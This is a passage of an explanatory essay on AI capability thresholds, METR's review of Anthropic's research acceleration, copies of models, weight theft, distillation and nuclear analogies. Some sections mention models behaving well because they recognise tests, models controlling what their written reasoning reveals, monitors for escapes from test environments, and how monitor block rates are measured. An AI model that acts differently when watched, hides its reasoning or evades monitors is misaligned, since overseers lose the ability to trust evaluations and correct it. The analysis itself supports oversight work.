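Kaplan replied by using Anthropic's own figures to argue against relying on loss alone. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Two OpenAI models are a stronger counterexample to Pachocki's proposal. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and an index score of 137, while o3 had a loss of 0.902 and a score of 149. A gate that stopped models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through.

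The difference comes from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) identifies two resulting problems in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Developers would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems, and they could use the delay to find better training methods. The first training run after the gate reopened might then produce a bigger jump in capability than the run the gate had delayed.

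A cap on pretraining could hold back the better-behaved models. In Anthropic's automated tests for misalignment, scores fell as the pretrained models got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan warns that this trend is hard to interpret because models have also become better at recognizing tests. The larger models may be better aligned, or they may behave well because they can tell they are being tested.

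Pachocki concedes several weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* lists. Developers train on different mixtures of data and test on different samples. Loss does not correspond to any task people care about. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, since some text is unpredictable. If that floor is 0.60, a model that goes from 0.76 to 0.70 has covered about 38 percent of the remaining distance. If the floor is 0.68, it has covered 75 percent. Pachocki expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger gains in ability near the floor, so evenly spaced limits could allow increasingly large jumps in ability.

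### Indices, dangerous abilities and research speed

A benchmark index scores the finished model, including any gains from reinforcement learning. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests through item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who took different exams. In the method's common form, a model of ability *θ* is expected to score 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))) on a benchmark of difficulty *b*, where *a* describes how sharply scores rise with ability. The method estimates *θ*, *a* and *b* from the available results, so it can place a model on the scale from any subset of the tests, as the reference notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain.

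The formula also shows why old tests stop being useful. With *a* set to 1, a model 4 units above a benchmark's difficulty should score 98.2 percent, and one 6 units above it 99.8 percent. A few mistakes in the answer key would hide that difference, so the index needs a steady supply of harder tests. Anthropic built its own version, the AECI, from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. Its data overlaps so little with the public data that its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's, according to a companion page, *Epoch AI*. A legislature could not simply write an AECI score into a law that covered every company.

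Tests of dangerous abilities come closest to what a government wants to know, but they arrive late and depend on how hard the testers try. Measuring how much AI speeds up research addresses the danger that worries Amodei, AI accelerating its own development. But because this is a rate, evaluators need scores from several models before they can see that it has changed.

| Quantity | When a company can first know it | What it can miss |
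|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, from the plan | Better algorithms, data and training methods |
| Pretraining loss | During pretraining; a rough forecast earlier | Gains from reinforcement learning |
| Benchmark index | Once a version of the model can take the tests | Abilities that no benchmark covers; gains on saturated tests |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Mostly during and after reinforcement learning | Dangers nobody tested for; abilities the testers failed to draw out |
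| Research speed-up | After several models | Very recent acceleration |

The best indicators of danger come late, and the quantities available early are poor ones. Kaplan would combine several of the later measures with auditors based inside the company, a delay before a model helps build its successor, and tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. A combination is harder to game than a single number, but someone has to decide what to do when the measures disagree.

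### Measuring a model that does not exist yet

A company discovers most of a model's capabilities during reinforcement learning, when it has already paid for pretraining and has weights worth stealing. It can try to act earlier by forecasting capabilities, testing unfinished versions, or stopping development at a lower capability level that gives warning of the dangerous one.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six forecasting methods by testing them against past results. The simpler methods predicted benchmark scores directly from training compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure, such as the rating a model would earn when people compared its answers with those of other models, and then derived the benchmark score from that. Apollo Research, which published a summary under the same title,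 used release dates and ratings to forecast scores for software work, hacking and AI research, with separate forecasts for agents with ordinary tools and agents that developers had carefully optimized.

A forecast from release dates could help a government planning a year or two ahead. It is much less useful at a gate, because two companies planning runs for the same month would get the same forecast even if one run were ten times larger. Loss is more useful here, and Kaplan agrees that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But a forecast of overall strength is not a forecast of a particular dangerous skill. Pachocki could link breakthroughs in mathematics to a loss of about 0.76 only after they had happened.

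Testing unfinished versions of a model gives direct evidence only if the tests still work. Pachocki expects current methods for auditing alignment to get worse as models become more aware that they are being evaluated or trained. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

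### The safety margin

An early-warning level needs to be far enough below the danger line to allow for measurement error and for any capability gained before the company acts. Suppose the danger line is 25 percent success for novices in a weapons simulation, and the figure for a company's models is rising by 3 points a month. The company tests every two months, needs another month to finish its safeguards, and its test results can be off by 4 points. If a model scores just below the warning level on one test, the figure could rise 9 points before the safeguards are ready, so the warning level can be no higher than 25 − 9 − 4 = 12 percent.

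If progress doubles to 6 points a month, the same calculation gives a warning level of 25 − 18 − 4 = 3 percent. Novices in the earlier example reached 5 percent with a search engine, so every model would trigger the warning, making it useless. To keep the level at 12 percent, the company would have to cut the whole cycle of testing and preparation from three months to six weeks.

OpenAI's data suggest that the pace can change by far more than that. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. A company with a model at 0.76 would need 2.7 years at the earlier pace to reach 0.70, roughly where Pachocki expects new abilities to appear, and less than five months at the later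 pace. The fit covers about a dozen models, few of them after the bend, so the new rate is uncertain. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation.

Anthropic's 2024 review showed that the company's early attempt to keep a margin of this kind failed because it could not measure the margin. A margin in calendar time, such as a fixed wait after training, doesn't require that measurement, but it protects less as AI development speeds up.

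### The judge and the condition for reopening

Estimates near a threshold will usually be uncertain, so a gate needs a rule for what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. OpenAI acted on Astra when it could not rule out the Critical level. Under that rule, development stops if the evidence is inconclusive. If a regulator instead had to prove that a model was dangerous before stopping it, development would continue, and the company would have little reason to pay for better tests.

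A company knows its own models best but has the most to lose from stopping. An outside evaluator has less at stake but depends on access to the models, and a regulator has legal power but may lack the staff to check technical claims. Pachocki would have developers commit themselves to common limits, so each company would judge its own compliance. The auditors that Kaplan wants inside companies would at least see the same data as the people deciding.

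Pachocki is more specific about reopening, and wants a standard to include "what concretely we'd need to achieve before going beyond it". One example is a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow, each with its own milestone. Kaplan accepts that more capable pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what its reasoning shows. But Kaplan thinks developers can still catch particular misbehavior, such as an escape from a test environment, if they strengthen the separate monitoring models along with the models being monitored. That would be an easier condition to meet than inventing a new kind of monitor.

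Each condition needs a measurable standard that a lab could fail to meet. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how well the company oversees its agents, the share of research that AI does, and the division of computing power. In the first results, reported by Infobae, monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by Anthropic's research and engineering agents, and a slower review of certain logs flags one or two cases per thousand. Neither figure counts the harmful actions that both systems missed. Low rates could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitors are poor. A judge deciding whether to reopen a gate would learn more if testers planted violations and measured the share that the monitors caught.

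Pachocki also doubts that safety work, even with AI's help, will speed up as much as pretraining could. If so, a gate with a real milestone would stay closed longer at each successive limit, and the pressure to weaken the milestone would grow.

### Anthropic's threshold for research speed

Anthropic has already had to apply the hardest kind of gate. Its safety policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, and the company had to state in its 2026 risk reports whether it had reached that threshold.

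In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought gave little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people have difficulty judging their own productivity. Anthropic had also reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) ran that figure through standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

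Anthropic's public risk report of August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR read, was less definite. The private version's central estimate was just below twofold. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

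METR had by then begun a much closer study. Between August 12 and October 29, it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time evaluators at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. They took no payment from Anthropic, but it gave them free use of its models.

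METR used the AECI to compare how fast Anthropic's scores had risen before and after October 2025, and found that they had risen 1.9 times as fast since then (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. After weighing the other evidence, most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

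The choice of baseline matters too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its public index began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024, as developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR's comparison period starts a month earlier, so it already includes most of that faster growth. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that Anthropic's growth in the early years may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent change look larger. METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast.

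Outsiders working from released models would have seen less acceleration. Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model reported an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because it includes models that the company had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October.

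The public cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted in a post reprinted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this makes METR's work harder to check. McCandlish argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". The argument is reasonable, and it would apply to almost any gate based on research speed, because the evidence of how fast a company is moving also shows its rivals how to speed up. An outside judge would therefore have to see that evidence in private.

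In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

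The index's interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so it could not show whether Anthropic had passed a factor of two. The gate would have stayed open if the threshold required proof of a doubling, since 1.5 was still possible, but it would have closed if the company had to rule out a doubling.

Anthropic's policy offers a way around this, because the threshold applies if the company either observes or expects the acceleration. In an amended filing for its stock market listing on November 10, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

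A threshold for research speed probably has to count expectations if it is to take effect in time, since observation takes several models. Counting expectations also gives the company's own judgment more weight. If the July models crossed the warning level, as METR says they may have, Anthropic took almost four months to declare the threshold met and finished training at least two more models in the meantime. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 the day before the declaration. The declaration did not by itself oblige the company to stop, because its promises to delay development also depend on what its competitors do.

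### A ceiling set by need

Anthropic's threshold, OpenAI's threshold and the compute limits in the proposed treaty are based on danger. Nobody appears to have proposed a ceiling for frontier AI based on need. Need matters in Toh and Jain's tier for teaching models and in the exceptions to Scher and colleagues' treaty, but danger sets the overall ceiling in both schemes.

For a narrow purpose, the method could look much like McNamara's. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a health ministry wants vaccines against new viruses as soon as possible. Researchers need 100 days to design a candidate, and testing and manufacture take another 300 days with or without AI. A model that designs a candidate in a week saves 93 days, and a better model that needs one day saves only 6 more. The time saved levels off, like the damage curve for Soviet cities, so the ministry could reasonably stop at the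 first model.

The flat part depends on AI being unable to shorten testing. A model that could reliably predict side effects might cut the 300 days too, and the ministry would then want the more capable model. A ceiling on general-purpose models would also have to serve every purpose the government recognized, so the most demanding purpose would set it. Neither scientific research nor cyber defense has an obvious point at which more ability stops being useful. What defenders need depends on the models attackers have, so a ceiling set by defenders' needs would rise with every improvement in the attackers' tools, much as the Air Force's request for missiles rose with the list of Soviet targets.

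## Where the comparison with nuclear force size fails for software

McNamara's criterion limited the size of the nuclear force. The United States had to build each Minuteman missile separately and dig a silo for it, so a ceiling of 1,000 was a real limit. An AI company pays to train a model once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow. A rule against training a more capable model doesn't limit how many copies of its current model the company can run, so a government that permits one dangerous model in practice permits thousands of copies of it.

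### One training run, 116,000 copies

Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. This is more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took, but the largest known run on *Epoch AI*'s list took about 5 × 10²⁶. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the company's chips deliver 10²⁶ ÷ (8.64 × 10⁶), or about 1.16 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

When training ends, the same chips can run the model. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains the usual rule for estimating the compute this takes, which is two operations per token for each weight the model uses, one multiplication and one addition. A model that uses a trillion weights at a time therefore needs 2 × 10¹² operations per token. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second, several times faster than people read, needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. The company's existing chips, at 1.16 × 10¹⁹ operations a second,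 can run about 116,000 copies at once.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions, and companies publish few of the numbers it needs.

| Change to the example | Copies |
|---|---|
| None | 116,000 |
| The model uses 100 billion weights per token | 1.16 million |
| Each copy writes 100 tokens a second | 58,000 |
| The chips work half as fast as they did in training | 58,000 |
| Each copy reads 25 tokens for every one it writes and reuses no earlier calculations | 4,500 |

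Reading makes the most difference. The basic example counts only the tokens a copy writes, but an agent working through a large body of code reads far more than it writes, and the chips must keep in memory what it has read. Epoch AI estimated that all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, running a leading open model, could together write 20 billion tokens a second if each request began with 8,000 tokens to read, but only 500 million if it began with 128,000. Companies avoid a lot of this work by storing calculations on material an agent has already read, so 4,500 is probably too low for most jobs.

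One reported figure falls between these extremes. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reported in September that more than 30,000 research and engineering agents were running simultaneously inside Anthropic. That figure covers only one kind of work at one company and excludes all copies serving customers.

A larger model does not necessarily mean fewer copies, as the LessWrong post *Before smart AI there will be many mediocre or specialized* shows. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as running the model on one, so a cluster that trained a model on *T* tokens in *N* seconds can afterwards process 3*T* ÷ *N* tokens a second, whatever the model's size. In the example, 10²⁶ operations are enough for about 17 trillion training tokens, which gives 5.8 million tokens a second, or the same 116,000 copies. Since developers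 have usually trained larger models on more text, larger models have tended to allow more copies. The formula describes pretraining and fits less well when much of the computation goes to reinforcement learning.

Testers usually measure what one copy of a model, or a small team of copies, can do. But thousands of copies can divide a task, try many solutions and keep the best one, so a model could stay under a capability threshold in every test while a large group of its copies exceeds it. The LessWrong post argues that AI may first change the world through large amounts of mediocre thinking. The 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face in July worked together in ways that nobody had planned.

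However, developers increasingly get better answers by letting a model spend more computing power on each task. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that this reduces the number of copies a company can run at once. If the hardest tasks took 100 times as much computing power per copy, the cluster in the example could run about 1,160 copies at full strength. Better methods may offset this. The *Compute Forecast* for the 2025 scenario AI 2027 predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, on 6 percent of its computing power. This forecast assumes very large gains in efficiency.

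### Theft

Governments can count warheads and, if they agree to, destroy them. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) explains that a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and that inspectors can find tiny traces of them. Destroying a known copy of a model's weights accomplishes little if other copies may exist.

Weights are also easy to move. The weights of Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. They would fit on a portable drive, and an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second office connection could transfer them in about three and a half hours. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original file in place, so the owner may never notice, whereas a stolen warhead would be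 missing from its bunker.

This is one reason public evidence of theft is thin. The best-known leak happened in 2023, when Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers and somebody posted them online about a week later. Meta had shared that model fairly widely, so the leak is weak evidence of how well companies protect the weights of their best models now. Amodei has asked for stronger protection against theft, The Indian Express reports, and Anthropic has moved its weights to more tightly restricted clusters, but neither is evidence of how often thieves succeed.

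The philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security and concluded that even a laboratory as closely guarded as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas, leaving rival teams close behind. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarizes his argument. Theft would be worse for AI in one respect. The Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium and build a bomb after its spies delivered the design, while a government that stole a model's weights could use the model as soon as it loaded the weights onto enough chips.

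### Imitation

A rival can also copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains another model on the answers.

Copying most of a frontier model's capabilities may be cheap. In *What I learned this week*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel guesses that a trillion tokens of its output might be enough. Those tokens would cost $25 million at the $25 per million that Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.6. Patel says he has no idea whether a trillion is right, but even ten times as many would cost a leading developer only $250 million.

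American companies hide their models' written reasoning to make distillation harder, but Patel doubts that this will work. A customer can tell the model to skip the hidden reasoning and set out its steps in the answer. Much of an agent's skill also shows in the files it edits and the commands it runs, which customers can see if the work happens on their own computers. Companies that sell coding tools built on someone else's model can also train their own models on the final code that users accepted, which may be better than the original model's first attempt.

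How much Chinese developers owe to distillation is disputed. Less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were illicitly distilling American models. It hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Others took the model as evidence that Chinese companies no longer simply copy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, described it as genuinely capable, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

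Both sides may be partly right, because a developer can distill some skills and develop others itself. The proportion matters because an American limit on building would slow Chinese companies only as far as they depend on imitation. Nuclear planners did not have to consider this, because the Soviet Union could not build missiles just by observing American ones.

### Publication

Many developers deliberately publish their models' weights, and the most capable of these models come mostly from Chinese developers. Anyone can then copy the weights, and the publisher cannot take them back. The AI Security Institute calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

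The gap between the best open models and the best closed ones has shrunk. In November 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open models were about a year behind, according to TIME's *The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models Might Be Shrinking*. It suggested that governments could use that time to assess new abilities before everyone had them. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind in hacking ability, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. The shorter estimate comes from 70 separate tasks. The longer one comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, which the institute considers weaker evidence because it ran fewer of them.

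In September, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, estimated that open models generally lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its result is close to Epoch AI's latest estimate of four months. The newest figures are from the engineer Sebastian Raschka, who scores every model on one fixed benchmark index. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, open models have mostly arrived two to six months after a closed model with the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier.

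These estimates are rough. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind, whereas Epoch AI found that the same model took about 16 months to match the first GPT-4. The two methods differ by more than a year, so a difference of a month or two between current estimates means little. The trackers also compare open models with closed models that the public can use. Companies often have stronger models in-house, so the trackers underestimate how far open models are behind the true frontier.

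Someone who has a model's weights may still lack the chips to run it. Kimi K3 needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and Mozilla lists 64 or more for serving it properly. Tom's Hardware reports that on a general intelligence index, the best open model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the best open model overall, and the best one that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. The chips are a weaker barrier than they look, though. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* notes that almost any cloud company can run an open model and sell access to it. A criminal can therefore pay to use one without owning any chips.

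Nuclear history gives some reason to hope that AI companies will limit which model weights they publish. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* argues that only nine countries have nuclear weapons mainly because most governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided not to build them. Rules and pressure added to the drawbacks, but a government willing to accept them could usually have succeeded. AI companies also choose whether to publish weights, and some are becoming more reluctant. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, but took 96 days to release those of Llama 3.1 and has since moved to closed models. Alibaba published a small model under a permissive license but restricts commercial use of a much larger one.

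Restraint by most AI companies would achieve less than restraint by most countries has achieved with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's bomb did not give other countries one, but when a company publishes a model with a dangerous ability, everyone who can rent chips has that ability. A threshold on publication would therefore need almost complete compliance, which politics makes unlikely in the near term. After the White House hinted at restricting Chinese models, 235 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an open letter against limits on open models within days, according to @IT.

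### Enough and too much

McNamara used assured destruction to decide when the United States had enough nuclear forces, whereas most AI thresholds mark the point where a model can do too much. Both limits are numbers at which to stop, but uncertainty affects them in opposite ways.

A planner who is unsure how much damage will deter an enemy buys extra weapons, as McNamara's staff did when they gave each leg of the triad twice the megatonnage that the criterion required. This caution suited the Air Force's ambitions, so McNamara could offer the services a generous margin and call it prudence. An official who is unsure where a model becomes dangerous should set the limit lower, as Scher and colleagues did in their treaty. Caution then conflicts with the companies' ambitions, so an AI threshold has to withstand more pressure than McNamara's criterion did. Giving the companies a generous margin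 would defeat the purpose of the limit.

A country can also limit its nuclear forces to a sufficient size without its rivals doing the same. The United States stopped at 1,054 intercontinental missiles and let the Soviet Union build 1,440, because the extra Soviet missiles did little to reduce the damage that surviving American forces could do in return. A large Soviet missile defense would have mattered more, which is why McNamara worried about one. A limit based on how dangerous a model is does not protect a country that adopts it alone. If the United States refused to build a model that could design a pathogen and another country built such a model, Americans would still face the danger. The limit works only if everyone else agrees to it or lacks the means to exceed it.

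A government would also find it harder to feel that it had enough AI than enough nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI's strategic value increases continuously, whereas a country's first nuclear weapon immediately changes its position. Each improvement in AI is worth something to a military or a company, but none is decisive. This may change, since a model that could disable a rival's nuclear forces would be a sharp break, and those who warn about superintelligence expect such breaks. But the argument describes the present fairly well, and it explains why a need-based threshold for general-purpose models is so hard to set.

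Nuclear missiles deter while they sit in silos, so a government gives up very little by not having more than it needs, whereas AI is useful only when it runs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) estimates that most of the computing power available for AI is used to run models rather than train them. A company that stops at a threshold loses sales immediately, and a company that keeps running its best model may be using it to build the next one. McNamara could set the number of missiles without changing the war plan in Omaha, but an AI regulator who decided what companies may build and ignored how they used it would miss one of the main ways that new capability arises.

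### The argument over nuclear comparisons

Writers on AI disagree about whether nuclear history is useful to them. Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from it. They cover deterrence, international inspection, the regulation of power plants, and the years when scientists first foresaw the bomb. None of Hatz's headings covers how a government decides that its own arsenal is large enough, so the comparison with assured destruction has had much less scrutiny than the comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs.

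Objections to the comparison rest mostly on physical differences. Chatham House argues that controlling uranium and plutonium physically stops countries from making a bomb, while nothing comparable stops people from using software. A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists makes a similar argument. Because dozens of companies in many countries develop AI, it recommends that policymakers focus on norms of responsible behavior and look to cyberspace, outer space and biological weapons for models. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's security research center CISAC, warns that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

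These objections are strong against copying nuclear institutions but weaker against limits on training. In 2026 only a few companies could train a frontier model, and they needed tens of thousands of specialized chips. AI is easy to spread once it exists, but frontier models are still fairly hard to create. Scher and colleagues' case for acting before the training run depends on this difference.

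*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) argues that AI resembles nuclear technology in its consequences, because some failures would be catastrophic and irreversible, but not in its physics. The paper concludes that AI needs similarly serious oversight, such as outside audits and incident reports, and that the overseers must work far faster than nuclear ones did.

Hatz goes further and argues that the differences are part of what makes the comparison useful. Comparisons can supply a vocabulary, as when Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang adapted mutual assured destruction into their idea of deterrence by sabotage. They can show what to avoid, and they can make bold proposals respectable, since governments seriously discussed international control of atomic energy in the 1940s. On this view, finding that an IAEA for AI would not work is a useful result.

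This is a good defense of studying nuclear history, but it would justify studying almost anything, since any comparison yields either a similarity or an instructive difference. It doesn't show that we can learn more about AI from nuclear history than from the history of aviation or encryption. Hatz's selection also favors the comparison. The review includes only works that use a nuclear case or theory to make recommendations about AI, and most people who think the comparison is worthless wouldn't write such a work.

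In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The superpowers agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only after each became vulnerable to the other. Amodei recommends nearly the opposite order for AI. According to The Indian Express, he argues that widening the American lead over the next three to five years could create more room to negotiate limits with China.

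Boudreaux and colleagues' reading suggests that China would see limits agreed from such a position as a way of locking in its inferiority. Amodei could answer that a government with a comfortable lead can offer better terms. The Baruch Plan is a single case, and tensions over Europe and Soviet suspicion of inspectors also contributed to its failure. But it suggests that the weaker side may reject a ceiling even if the stronger side finds it reasonable.

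### A criterion that users do not control

The most useful part of McNamara's method for AI is probably that his standard didn't depend on the people who wanted the weapons. It ignored the target list, so he could refuse missiles without arguing over every target. The same approach could help a regulator, because a company will always have another customer who needs a slightly more capable model, and an army will always have a rival whose models are improving. If the limit depended on the merits of each use, it would rise with each good argument.

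The criterion for nuclear force size survived partly because McNamara, who held it, outranked the generals who asked for missiles, and because Congress controlled the money. When AI companies write their own thresholds, the executives who set the limit also want the capability. Even a separate, carefully derived criterion is easy to rewrite when an interested party controls it. xAI and Google both loosened their thresholds in 2025.

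McNamara's ceiling of 1,000 Minuteman missiles owed more to what Congress would accept than to his criterion, but it still held for years. An AI limit could also be partly arbitrary and still work, provided it was low enough to prevent the danger. That condition is harder to meet for AI, because a missile ceiling that was a few hundred too high cost money, while an AI ceiling that is slightly too high might fail completely.

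### Chips as launchers

Arms control treaties have mostly limited things that inspectors can see. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, as McKenna and Land recount. In AI, the closest equivalent of a launcher is a chip, a physical object that few factories can make and that a frontier model cannot run without.

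A limit on chips restricts both training and running models. If the cluster in the example were a tenth of its size, the training run would take 1,000 days instead of 100, and the finished model could run as about 11,600 copies instead of 116,000. The limit would also apply to models that somebody had stolen, distilled or published, whereas a rule on training cannot restrict a model that already exists. This is the main reason to think that nuclear ceilings translate better into limits on hardware than into limits on models.

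Sastry and colleagues, who favor using chips to govern AI, acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation, and that released model weights can undermine controls on hardware. Chips also have many harmless uses, so removing nine-tenths of a company's chips would stop medical research and office software along with the dangerous work, whereas removing missiles by treaty took nothing from the public. Scher and colleagues would therefore have inspectors monitor what the chips do and leave most of them running.

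Chips can also become more capable while their number stays the same. McNamara capped the number of missiles but still proposed putting several warheads on each one, and better software similarly lets each chip do more. If algorithms become three times more efficient in a year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the reduced cluster could train an equally capable model in about 333 days instead of 1,000. Newer chips add to the effect. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size is growing 3.4 times a year, through both more chips and better ones. A treaty would therefore have to limit operations per second rather than the number of chips. New START avoided the problem by capping warheads as well as launchers, but nobody can count the copies of a model in the same way, since a company can start or stop thousands of them in minutes.

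Nuclear negotiators also worry about breakout, the time a country would need to build a weapon after abandoning an agreement. Scher and colleagues accept a short breakout time because their treaty lets existing chips remain in use, and a government that expelled the inspectors could quickly use those chips for training. If members destroyed their chips and the factories that make them, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the looser version to preserve the benefits of today's models. It depends on other governments noticing a violation and acting within the time it takes to train a model, which is 100 days in the example with the full cluster.
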